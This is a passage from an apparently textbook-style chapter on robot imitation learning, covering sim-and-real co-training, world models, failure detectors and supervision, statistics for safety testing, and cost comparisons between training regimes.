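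Engineers can also rebuild a particular real scene from scans or video, and general-purpose AI models can now do much of this work. In one 2026 system, Agentic RSR, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra turned videos of robot workspaces into simulated scenes and wrote programs to control the robots. Its programs succeeded in simulation on 10 of 18 tasks, and 8 of those 10 also worked on real robots. In a harder benchmark, Video2World, agents must rebuild both the scene and the behaviour shown in a video. The best agent succeeded in 25.5% of cases, compared with 58.8% for reconstructions made with human help. GPT-6 Astra recovered object shapes more accurately than any other agent but succeeded in only 10.7% of cases, so accurate shapes are not enough to make a scene usable.

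### Training on simulated and real data together

A learner can clone simulated and real demonstrations together instead of practising in the simulator. This is called *co-training*. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, using a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped object to a target position. A person controlled the arm to record 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations, and a planning program produced 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. The researchers trained policies on mixtures of the two in several proportions and tested each policy 20 times on the real arm.

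| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With 150 real demonstrations, the policy trained only on real data succeeded every time, so adding simulated data could not improve its success rate. The table probably overstates the benefit of simulated data somewhat, because each row shows the best of eight mixtures. However, with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture did better than real data alone.

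Wei and colleagues then used a second simulator in place of the real world, which let them control exactly how the two environments differed and run 200 trials per policy. The benefit of extra simulated data eventually levelled off. In their fitted formula, doubling the simulated demonstrations reduced the squared error in the policy's actions by about 18%, while doubling those from the target environment reduced it by about 33%. Matching the physics of the two environments improved performance by 15.5%.

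Making the two environments look identical, however, made the policy slightly worse. They still had different physics and needed different actions, and the policy could no longer tell which one it was in. Adding a label that identified the environment restored its performance. When the physics matched too, making the images identical helped. Recognising the simulator therefore harms a discriminator, which should judge only behaviour, but helps a policy that has to act differently in each environment. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that successful policies represent the two kinds of data similarly but can still tell them apart. Strengthening both properties raised success by about another 20%.

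In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also found gains from training on simulated and real data together. Across six tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, average success rose from 45.3% to 83.2%. Success at closing a cabinet door rose from 10% to 100%, and the average for the other five tasks rose from 52% to 80%. When the simulated camera's view differed noticeably from the real one's, success at moving a cup fell from 95% to 70%. The best proportion of simulated data for the cup task was 99%, but going slightly higher reduced success to as little as 60%.

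Adding real data to simulated data does not always help. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations per task succeeded in 53% of trials over three tasks, compared with 47% when trained on 100 real and 400 simulated ones. With only 20 trials per task, that difference could be chance. On the one task where 800 simulated demonstrations were also tested alone, they worked better than either mixture. The researchers suggest that differences in appearance between the real and simulated data may have limited the benefit of combining them.

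### Learned world models

A *world model* is a simulator learned from recordings instead of built from hand-written physics. Given recent observations and a possible action, it predicts what will happen next, often as video. Training compares each prediction with what the recording shows. The policy can then practise inside the model, with each prediction serving as the starting point for the next.

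Xu, Li and Yu (2020) point out in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* that learning such a model is also imitation learning, with the environment as the "expert" that responds to each state and action with a next state. Training only on recorded steps is then a form of behaviour cloning, and its errors can compound in the same way. They show that adversarial training can imitate environments more effectively. In driving, the multi-step training of *Apollo World*'s traffic model, described earlier, addresses the same problem.

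World models are least reliable where the learner leaves the recorded data, which is also where the learner most needs an accurate simulator. Gao and colleagues note that demonstrations contain few failures, so a model trained on them tends to predict that actions will succeed. If every recorded gripper closes firmly around a cup, the model may show the cup rising even when the learner misses it. A policy trained on these predictions may never learn to retry a failed grasp. Some developers therefore add recordings of robots playing on their own, which include more slips and collisions. A traffic model has a similar problem if its recordings contain few examples of how drivers respond to a car that pulls out dangerously.

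These models can be useful in robotics despite such errors. DreamGen, a 2025 system, used a video model trained on a humanoid's recordings to generate videos of other tasks. A separate network estimated the actions in each video so that a policy could copy them. Starting with real demonstrations of a single pick-and-place task, the humanoid learned 22 new behaviours. However, the estimated actions may be wrong, and Ye and colleagues warn that a generated video can look plausible but be physically impossible.

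VLAW (2026) alternates between improving the world model and the policy. Recordings of the policy running on a real robot improve the world model, which then generates more runs for training the policy. This raised real success by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. Training on the successful real runs alone also helped, but VLAW did 11.6% better. The second comparison is more informative because both methods used the same real runs. The real runs also keep correcting the world model in the situations the current policy reaches, though a later policy may reach others.

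### Measuring whether simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator can help engineers choose a policy even if the success rates it gives are wrong, as long as it ranks policies correctly. To check this, engineers run several policies in the simulator and in the real world and calculate a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a related measure, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which uses the scores instead of their order.

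Suppose two simulators rank four policies as follows:

| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| B | 70% | 95% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| D | 20% | 50% | 50% |

Each simulator swaps one neighbouring pair of policies, so both have a rank correlation of 0.8. But the swapped policies differ in reality by 10 points for simulator 1 and by 30 for simulator 2. The *mean maximum rank violation* accounts for the size of these differences. For each policy, engineers find the largest real difference between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average the results over all policies. This gives 5 points for simulator 1 and 15 for simulator 2, and lower is better.

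Gao and colleagues report that SIMPLER, which recreates real robot set-ups in simulation, predicts real results far better than error on held-out demonstrations does. A world model can also be used to predict real results. On tabletop tasks, success rates inside the video model WorldGym had a correlation of 0.78 with real success rates, so a linear prediction from the simulated scores would account for about 61% (0.78²) of the variation in real success. This is good enough to rule out weak policies but may not separate the best ones. In Cowling's robot study, a similarly strong relationship between held-out error and success disappeared among policies trained on equal numbers of demonstrations, so engineers should also check the correlation among closely matched policies.

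Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate perfectly with real ones, for example if the simulator adds 20 points to every policy's rate. To estimate a policy's real success rate, engineers can test it in the same situations in the simulator and on the robot, then correct for the average difference. If the policy succeeds in 80% of these simulated trials and 66% of the matching real ones, the difference is 14 points, so a success rate of 82% over thousands of simulated trials becomes an estimate of 68%. SureSim uses this idea to calculate a range for the real success rate. It needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials than testing on the robot alone to reach similar precision.

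The real trials used to check a simulator should be separate from those used to adjust it, because reusing the same trials would make the simulator look more accurate than it is. Engineers also need new trials when the policies or conditions change. A simulator that ranks slow, careful policies correctly may misrank faster ones, because their success depends more on friction and delay.

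## Where mistakes happen and how harm is limited

Engineers still have to find out how the chosen policy behaves in the real world, no matter how well a simulator ranks policies. Where a learner makes its first mistakes depends largely on whether it trained from data alone, with a simulator, or with an expert it could ask.

A learner trained only on recordings makes its first mistakes when it first acts, which is after release if the engineers skip supervised trials. In a simulator, a learner can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone, but only in ways the simulator can represent. A learner that practises in the real world and queries an expert makes its first mistakes under supervision.

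| Regime | Where the first mistakes happen | What remains untested at release |
|---|---|---|
| Data-only | In trials, or after release if there are none | How the policy behaves after its own errors |
| Simulator | In software | Anything the simulator leaves out or gets wrong |
| Queryable expert, real rollouts | In the world, with a supervisor | How the policy behaves with nobody ready to take over |

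Supervision also leaves gaps in the evidence, because when a supervisor takes over, nobody finds out whether the policy would have recovered. The interrupted runs probably include the ones that would have ended worst, so records of supervised driving provide the least evidence about the most dangerous moments.

### Who has control, and how quickly it can change hands

Supervising a rollout limits harm only if a person or controller can override the learner in time. In HG-DAgger, the person watching does this. An automatic safety controller, like the one Pan and colleagues used, reacts faster than a person, but only to dangers its designers anticipated.

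A human supervisor has to notice the problem, decide to act and move, and then the vehicle has to respond. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres in each second of this delay, and then needs about 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If a lorry is standing 60 metres ahead, a car that brakes at once stops just short of it, but one that brakes a second later hits it at about 20 metres per second.

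Lower speeds help a great deal. At 15 metres per second, a car travels 15 metres during a one-second delay and needs another 14 metres to stop. But some mistakes are too sudden for any supervisor to correct. A car that swerves sideways at 2 metres per second crosses a one-metre gap to the next lane in half a second.

Showing the supervisor what the policy is about to do gives them more time to intervene. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a robot arm a headset that displayed the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement, so the operator could take over before a mistake. The method, PHIL, also trained the policy to prefer the operator's movements to the ones it had planned. The average success rate was 70.3% with PHIL and 44.0% with HG-DAgger for one kind of policy, and 76.9% and 57.8% for another.

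Early takeover was not enough to produce this improvement. When the researchers cloned the corrections, early takeovers led to higher success than ordinary ones on two tasks, equal success on a third and lower success on a fourth. The study measured how well the policies did the tasks after training, not how much damage the early takeovers prevented.

### Watching a system that seldom fails

Supervision becomes harder as the policy improves. If a car needs help once in ten hours, its supervisor watches for ten hours to do a few seconds of work and must stay equally alert throughout.

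A human operator who is meant to take over when necessary may fail to do so. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with an operator at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency.

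This crash shows that a person at the wheel is not a sufficient safeguard if nobody checks that the person is watching. A single crash can't show how often supervisors lose concentration, and this one provides no evidence about imitation learning in particular.

Supervisors often have other work to do. In Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, 20 people supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while checking its labels for objects it had photographed. They reported difficulty dividing their attention between the two jobs and found alerts most useful when they were busy with the labels.

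The researchers compared two kinds of alert. One followed fixed rules, such as alerting the operator when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds. The other came from a program that had learned when human help was likely to be useful. The program gave fewer alerts than the fixed rules, 10.7 per ten-minute session against 17.0, and the robot explored more ground with it.

After an alert, the robot took an average of 11 seconds to resume useful exploration with the learned program and 14 with the fixed rules, a difference that could be due to chance. A robot stuck in a tunnel can usually wait that long. A car at 30 metres per second would travel 330 metres in 11 seconds, so a call for help is a useful safeguard only if the car can also stop safely on its own.

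### Robots that call for help

If a robot can detect when it needs help, nobody has to watch it all the time. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which adds a second network to do this. It uses the driving network's internal signals to estimate whether that network's steering is about to differ too much from the expert's. If so, the expert takes over, and only those states go into the training data.

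Zhang and Cho set the limit at a squared difference of 0.0025, or a difference of 0.05 on their steering scale of −1 to 1. About a fifth of the initial training examples exceeded this limit. In a racing simulator, a cloned policy with this safeguard completed all its laps, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of training, the policy no longer needed the expert.

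The expert was a program, so it took over instantly. In one extra run, the second network predicted disagreement a second ahead, which would give a person some warning, and the results were similar. The measure of disagreement covered only steering, so a failure to brake would not have counted.

Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of danger. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out that a robot arm moving through empty space can differ a lot from the expert without harm, while a tiny difference can ruin a grasp. Their method calls for help in two situations:

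- **The state is unfamiliar.** As in HG-DAgger, the sign is disagreement among several networks, here trained on different samples of the demonstrations.
- **The task is likely to fail.** Another network estimates the chance of completing the task from the current state, with a discount for taking longer. The risk is one minus this estimate.

The operator chooses how often the robot may call a person, such as in 1% of time steps. The program then sets the thresholds for unfamiliarity and risk so that only 1% of the states visited so far exceeded each one. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a cylinder, unfamiliar states triggered calls in 1.15% of steps and risky ones in 0.79%. The robot gets control back only when its actions are close to the person's and the risk has fallen below its median. This risk limit is stricter than the one that triggers a call, which prevents control from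 switching back and forth.

Without help, the policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behavior cloning. In a separate test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, while the people played a memory game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, the people had to watch all three robots constantly, and the robots completed 5.1 tasks on average.

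However, a budget reflects how much time people have rather than how dangerous the policy is. If a policy is unsafe in 5% of states, thresholds set to call a person in 1% of states will miss most of the unsafe ones. If the policy is almost never unsafe, the same thresholds will still produce calls.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Researchers usually test failure detectors on policies that fail often, because otherwise they would have few failures to detect. For example, *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reports 79% accuracy for its best detector on simulated household tasks, chosen because the policy succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time.

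Suppose a detector catches 79% of failures and wrongly flags 21% of successful runs. What an alarm means then depends on how often the policy fails. For 10,000 runs:

| Share of runs that fail | Failures caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,950 | 1,050 | 79% |
| 10% | 790 | 1,890 | 29% |
| 1% | 79 | 2,079 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,098 | 0.4% |

In the last row, a supervisor answers more than 260 alarms for each real failure, and would probably soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about 8 of the 9,990 successful runs.

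Whether false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) considered a simulated robot arm that stops and restarts its task after every alarm, and calculated how many false alarms a detector can raise before it wastes more than it saves. Suppose one run in ten fails, and stopping a failed run early saves a fifth of what a false alarm wastes. In 100 runs, stopping all ten failures saves as much as two false alarms waste, so the detector can interrupt at most two of the 90 successful runs, or 2.2%. Using values from their own experiments, the researchers found that the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs, even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately. A simple monitor that they tuned to a 5% false-alarm rate wasted more than it saved.

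These setbacks consist of lost time and restarts. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it would matter far more, and many more false alarms would be acceptable.

An early alarm is also of little use if nothing can be done about the problem. The researchers took 66 failed runs, returned the simulator to many points in each, and tried again from there. In 14 of the runs, they found a point from which the policy would probably have succeeded at least half the time if it had carried on. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, sometimes lets go, and backs away before trying again, raised the number of such runs to 34. In the other 32, even a perfect detector would have needed to trigger a better response, such as help from a person.

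### Do the detectors detect anything?

*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a serious flaw in common tests of failure detectors. In many of these tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until time is up. A clock that raises an alarm after a set number of steps can therefore identify most failures without using any information about what the robot is doing.

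Li and colleagues compared such a clock with FIPER, a published detector, on five tasks. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four tasks. On PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. Among runs still in progress a quarter of the way through the time limit, FIPER's score on PushT fell to 0.533, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

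Li and colleagues confirmed the explanation with 816 new simulated runs of another policy. Changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's score from 0.500 to 0.965. The clock did not do significantly better than FIPER on a measure that penalises late alarms, so engineers should prefer that kind of measure. They also tested whether camera images improved predictions based on the robot's position and actions. The images did help, but by much less than the target they had set in advance. They conclude that useful early warning remains unproven.

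Failure detectors can also become unreliable in new conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested them on a robot facing clutter, different lighting and unfamiliar objects, using F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of failures caught. With one robot policy, an existing detector averaged 0.41 over a range of alarm thresholds. Training and calibrating it on deliberately altered scenes raised the average to 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. The improved detector beat that baseline with a second robot policy and in both simulated tests.

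Some systems are designed only to detect failures after they start. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes one, Sentinel, that checks for erratic movements and lack of progress. This can stop a robot from repeating a failed grasp, but it cannot prevent sudden failures such as dropping a glass.

Detection seems to work better for a single, well-defined mistake. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) used one human correction to teach a robot not to hit the steam handle of a coffee machine. When the researchers then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, the detector flagged the danger and the robot avoided the handle every time. The paper does not report how often the detector raises false alarms.

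### How much testing a safety claim needs

Ten successes out of ten sounds conclusive, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If a policy fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)^n, or approximately e^(−pn).

This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The approximation is slightly too high for small n, so the table gives exact values:

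| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that is still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A robot that passes all 120 trials and then does 1,000 jobs a day could still fail 25 times a day, a rate of 2.5%. A single failure in the 120 trials would raise the estimated upper limit on its failure rate to 3.9%.

The rule applies only to what the engineers tested. With a person available to help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 20 of 20 trials. That gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate of the robot and person together, but the robot alone failed 27 times in 100. The trials must also be independent and resemble actual use. Running the same ten layouts 12 times each is much weaker evidence than running 120 different layouts. Retraining creates a new policy, so strictly speaking the count of trials starts again, a particular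 problem for methods like DAgger that retrain after every round.

The same reasoning applies to miles driven. An operator would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its fleet has fewer than one per 100 million miles.

The largest published record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo (2026) reported on more than 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, regardless of who was at fault.

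On its data page, Waymo gives the 94% reduction as 47 fewer serious crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, luck could have played a part. But if the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is still at least about 84% at the 95% confidence level. This is strong evidence that the service has had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets.

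These figures are weaker evidence about other places and about fatal crashes alone. Analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Atlanta accounts for 5.4 million of the miles, and at the average human rate, drivers there would have had about one serious crash over that distance, so Atlanta's record alone shows very little. The total also combines different versions of the software, and a new version starts with no miles of its own. The figures do not show how much any one training method contributed, because they describe a complete service, including its maps, sensors and operating rules.

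### The case for each regime as the safest

Training only on recordings exposes nobody to a half-trained policy, and the engineers can inspect all the training data before the machine moves. This is a considerable advantage for a surgical robot or a car on a public road, but it only postpones the learner's first mistakes. Unless the engineers run supervised trials before release, the public will be the first to see how the policy handles its own errors. Those trials need the same supervisors and safeguards as a project that trains its policy in the real world.

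A simulator lets the learner practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. Engineers can also run 30,000 trials overnight, which no real test programme could match. However, 30,000 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate only in the simulator. If the same policy has also passed 120 real trials, those trials alone support an upper limit of only 2.5% on its real failure rate. A tighter limit requires evidence that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter, and rare failures are the hardest to check.

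When an expert supervises real rollouts, the learner faces real physics and real people, and the expert can prevent harm and show the learner what to do. This is a strong argument for supervising a slow robot that can stop safely at any moment. The argument is much weaker for a fast car, because some mistakes do damage before a person can react. In tasks where one wrong action is irreversible, advice after the mistake comes too late. Engineers can avoid this danger by querying the expert in a simulator, as Zhang and Cho did, but then they depend on the simulator's accuracy again.

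## Counting the costs and choosing a regime

Safety is one reason to prefer a regime, and cost is the other. The three regimes spend money on different things:

| Cost | Data-only | Simulator | Queryable expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Recording every demonstration | Recording a smaller set | Answering or supervising in every round |
| Robot time | Recording and testing | Checking the simulator and testing | Rollouts in every round, unless they are simulated |
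| Resets and repairs | After each demonstration | After each real check | After each rollout, including bad ones |
| Simulator | None | Building, validating and updating it | Optional |
| Computing | A few training runs | Training plus a great many simulated runs | Retraining each round, plus the answers if the expert is a program |
| Failures | In trials or after release | Where the simulator was wrong | During training, under supervision |

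Most of a simulator's cost is upfront, while an operator costs the same for each demonstration. The cheapest regime therefore depends on how much data the task needs.

### Demonstrations, labels and minutes of standby

Suppose a driver earns $40 an hour and makes 1,000 decisions in a 100-second run. Recording the run costs $1.11 and yields 1,000 labelled states, at about 0.1 cents each. If the driver instead labels saved images from the learner's runs and spends five seconds on each, a label costs 5.6 cents, or 50 times as much.

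If a driver sits in the car and takes over for 30 steps per run, each label costs 3.7 cents. Once the policy needs help in only one run out of ten, the driver has to watch ten runs to produce the same 30 labels, and each label costs 37 cents. Corrections get more expensive as the policy improves because most of the driver's pay covers time spent watching.

The choice of unit can change which regime looks better. Foster and colleagues counted whole runs and found that queries do not help in the worst case. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted labelled states instead and found that queries can help a great deal. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label at a time. It runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next run. After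 N labels, its imitation gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

μT · (log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)) / N,

where μ is recoverability and |Π| is the number of available policies, as before.

To compare this with cloning, let C be the price of a query divided by the price of one recorded state and action. The money for N queries would buy CN recorded pairs, or CN/T demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning is of the order of

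RT · log|Π| / (CN),

where R is the most reward one run can earn. Leaving out constants, STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. If every decision can earn a point, R is 1,000, and with a μ of 10 the threshold is 100. The driver's labels on saved images, at 50 times the price of recorded ones, fall below it. The labels from a policy that rarely needs help, at 333 times the price, do not. If the only reward is one point for finishing and a single mistake can lose it, R/μ is 1 and the guarantee gives no reason to pay extra for queries.

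The result assumes a deterministic expert that the learner can represent, discrete actions, and free rollouts. Free rollouts are the least realistic assumption for a robot, because STAGGER needs a new rollout for every label. A thousand labels at five seconds each take 1.4 hours of the driver's time, but the rollouts take 28 hours. The labels cost $56, while the rollouts cost $556 if robot time is $20 an hour. STAGGER is better suited to a simulator, or to a machine that is already running for other reasons.

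Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four simulated walking and running tasks with 1,000 steps per run. On several, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. Its advantage was smaller on the two easier tasks, Ant and Hopper.

### Published prices

Robot arms usually learn from *teleoperation*, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimated what this costs in North America from a web survey and their own records, with the help of an AI model. Their operators spent 36 to 65 seconds on each demonstration, including resets and pauses, to get 11 to 28 seconds of data. The estimate also assumes that a quarter of demonstrations are unusable and that supervision and review add 45% to the operator's cost. Under these assumptions, if operators earn $40 an hour, each usable hour of data costs about $290, with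 a plausible range of $190 to $520, excluding the robot and the room. A Chinese supplier quoted $117 an hour for the full service.

Harder tasks take longer to demonstrate. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) reports about 48 seconds per demonstration, including resets, for its teleoperated tasks. *Duet* (2026), in which two robots work together, reports an average of 228 seconds per successful demonstration. Some set-ups also need a second person, as in *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), where teleoperation produced about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour.

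A simulator can also produce demonstrations for cloning, without the learner practising in it. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a coding agent studies one recording of the real scene, rebuilds the task in simulation and writes a program that performs it. A video model then makes the simulated images look like real camera footage. The system cost an average of $26 per task, plus $0.80 per demonstration. It becomes cheaper than a North American price of $2.86 per demonstration after about 14 demonstrations, and cheaper than the Chinese quote, which comes to $1.16, after about 76.

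Over five tasks on a real two-armed robot, policies trained on 100 of the cheap demonstrations per task succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of teleoperated demonstrations. Policies trained on the same simulated movements with ordinary simulator images succeeded in only 26 of 100. The low price depends on running the video model on rented processors. At the published price of a commercial video service, each demonstration would cost $12 to $63 to render.

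Break-even points like these depend heavily on the assumed wage. *SUN* (2026) assumes only $7.25 an hour for the operator and $0.51 an hour for a graphics processor, and finds that generated demonstrations become cheaper after 35 demonstrations on average. If the operator earned $40 an hour, the same calculation would give about six.

### Fewer hours per correction

People can also save time by supervising several robots at once. In *Zetta-RSR*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the human effort behind a policy for five household tasks. The first 300 demonstrations took 32 person-hours and yielded 12 hours of data. The resulting policy succeeded in 32.8% of trials. Another 300 took another 32 person-hours and raised the success rate to 68.4%.

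The researchers then used the time after the first 300 differently. An AI agent watched the policy, took over when the policy got into trouble, and returned control afterwards. One person supervised four robots working this way and collected 600 real runs in about six hours. With 600 simulated runs added, success reached 82.8%, although the agent was still taking over in 21.5% of attempts. A policy trained on the agent's corrections reached 79.2% without that help. Six extra person-hours therefore raised success more than 32 had, but person-hours exclude the agent's computing costs and the work of building it.

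Most of the gain came from the real runs. Adding only the simulated runs to the demonstrations raised success to 45.2%, and adding only the real ones raised it to 80.0%.

Another way to save time is to record demonstrations without the robot. In *RoboPaint* (2026), teleoperation took 2.57 times as long as doing the same task by hand for simple pick-and-place, and up to 5.33 times as long for harder tasks. A person can record demonstrations almost anywhere using a handheld gripper that has a camera and the same shape as the robot's own. Ye and colleagues point out that these recordings capture the gripper's movement but not the positions of the robot's joints.

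In *SteerUMI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used these grippers to replace HG-DAgger's robot rollouts. While a person does the task, the current policy predicts what it would have done from the same images. If the prediction differs too much from what the person does, the system keeps the rest of that demonstration as training data. A headset shows the person the policy's predicted paths and the places where the two previously differed.

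One comparison used a single handheld set-up and a single robot on a cube-stacking task, with 100 training examples per round. The robot took 1.5 minutes per example, including resets, or 150 minutes per round. A handheld attempt took 30 seconds, but only about half the attempts were useful, so a round took 100 minutes, a third less than with the robot.

| | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 4 | Total collection time |
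|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 0.84 | 0.88 | not run | 460 minutes for three rounds |
| SteerUMI | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 410 minutes for four rounds |

The scores give partial credit, such as 0.3 for picking up a cube, so they are not success rates. HG-DAgger learned more from each round, probably because its examples came from the robot's own mistakes. SteerUMI made up the difference with an extra round and still finished sooner. The comparison covers one task, and the starting policy already had 1,954 demonstrations.

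SteerUMI is closer to the data-only regime than to the queryable-expert one. The learner never moves anything, so the training data contain states that the person reached, not states that follow from the learner's errors. The headset partly makes up for this by steering people towards what the policy would do. Demonstrations that are easy to collect can still make a policy worse if they pull it away from what it already does well. Without the headset, a round of new data lowered success from 80% to 40% at folding clothes and from 40% to 15% at stacking cubes. With the headset, success rose to 90% and 55%.

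### A budget for a packing robot

Suppose a company wants a robot arm to pack items into boxes. Every price in this table is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Item | Assumed price |
|---|---|
| Operator | $40 an hour |
| Robot and workspace | $20 an hour |
| One demonstration, with reset (3 minutes) | $3 |
| One supervised run with a correction, with reset (4 minutes) | $4 |
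| Takeover controls and retraining software | $1,000 |
| Building a simulator | $6,000 |
| Checking the simulator with 20 hours of real runs | $1,200 |
| Computing for simulated practice | $500 |

The budget also assumes that a policy cloned from 100 demonstrations fails on 30% of boxes, that doubling the demonstrations halves the failures, and that one supervised run is as useful as four demonstrations. Finally, it assumes that practice in the simulator can reach any target, which favors the simulator.

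Let N be the number of demonstrations that cloning alone would need. All three regimes start with 100 demonstrations, which cost $300. The totals in dollars are:

- data-only: 3N
- queryable expert: 300 + 1,000 + 4 × (N − 100)/4 = N + 1,200
- simulator: 300 + 6,000 + 1,200 + 500 = 8,000

| Target failure rate | N | Data-only | Queryable expert | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | $900 | $1,500 | $8,000 |
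| 5% | 600 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $8,000 |
| 1% | 3,000 | $9,000 | $4,200 | $8,000 |
| 0.3% | 10,000 | $30,000 | $11,200 | $8,000 |

Recordings alone are cheapest if the company can accept a failure rate above 5%. Corrections are cheapest for targets between 5% and 0.44%, the rate at which N reaches 6,800. For stricter targets, the simulator is cheapest.

The second change of regime is less certain than the first. If the simulator is slightly wrong about how bags slide, spending the $8,000 may not get the real failure rate below 1%, however long the robot practises. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.44%, the robot also has to pack about 680 boxes in a row without a failure. At $3 a run, that adds $2,040 under any regime.

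The first change depends mainly on how many demonstrations a supervised run is worth. If it is worth only two, corrections become cheaper at a failure rate of 2.7% instead of 5%. If it is worth less than 1.33, corrections never become cheaper, because a supervised run costs a third more than a demonstration. The change also depends on breakages. If one supervised run in 100 destroys goods worth $200, each run effectively costs $6, and the change comes at 3.9%.

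Cheaper simulators would change the comparison more than anything else. If a coding agent could build this one for the $26 that Zhang and colleagues report, the simulator's total would drop to about $2,030, more than half of it for checking the simulator against real runs. Corrections would then be cheapest only for targets between 5% and 3.6%.

The company also has to decide how low a failure rate is worth paying for. If the robot packs 1,000 boxes a day and each failure costs $1 to fix, cutting the failure rate from 5% to 1% saves $40 a day, so the extra $2,400 for corrections pays for itself in 60 days. If each failure breaks a $50 item, the corrections pay for themselves in a little over a day.

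### Five questions, in order

The budget assumes that all three regimes are available and safe. In practice, the answers to a few questions rule some of them out before price matters. The first question is the easiest to answer, and the rollouts used to answer it also help with the others.

1. **Does cloning already work in rollouts?** Engineers need some demonstrations in almost any project, so they can clone a policy first and test it under supervision. If it meets the target over the full length of the task, they can stop. If not, the checks described earlier can show whether the model is too small or the data too few.
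2. **Can a mistake be undone?** If it can, the learner may practise for real with someone watching. If it cannot, early practice belongs in a simulator, and real rollouts need a controller that prevents the mistake.
3. **Do the data cover the states the learner reaches?** If the recordings contain states like those where rollouts go wrong, giving them more weight may be enough. If not, the learner needs new demonstrations, a simulator or an expert.
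4. **Does a simulator predict real results?** If it ranks a few policies in the same order as real tests do, practice there is likely to help. If it doesn't, practice there may not improve real results.
5. **Can the expert answer in time?** An expert who is fast enough can take over during a run. A slower one can still label saved states afterwards, or answer while the machine waits.

If the recordings don't cover the failures, the simulator is unreliable and no expert is available, imitation learning can do little more. The remaining options are to make the task easier or to use a reward that someone can check.

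### A robot arm, a car and a small language model

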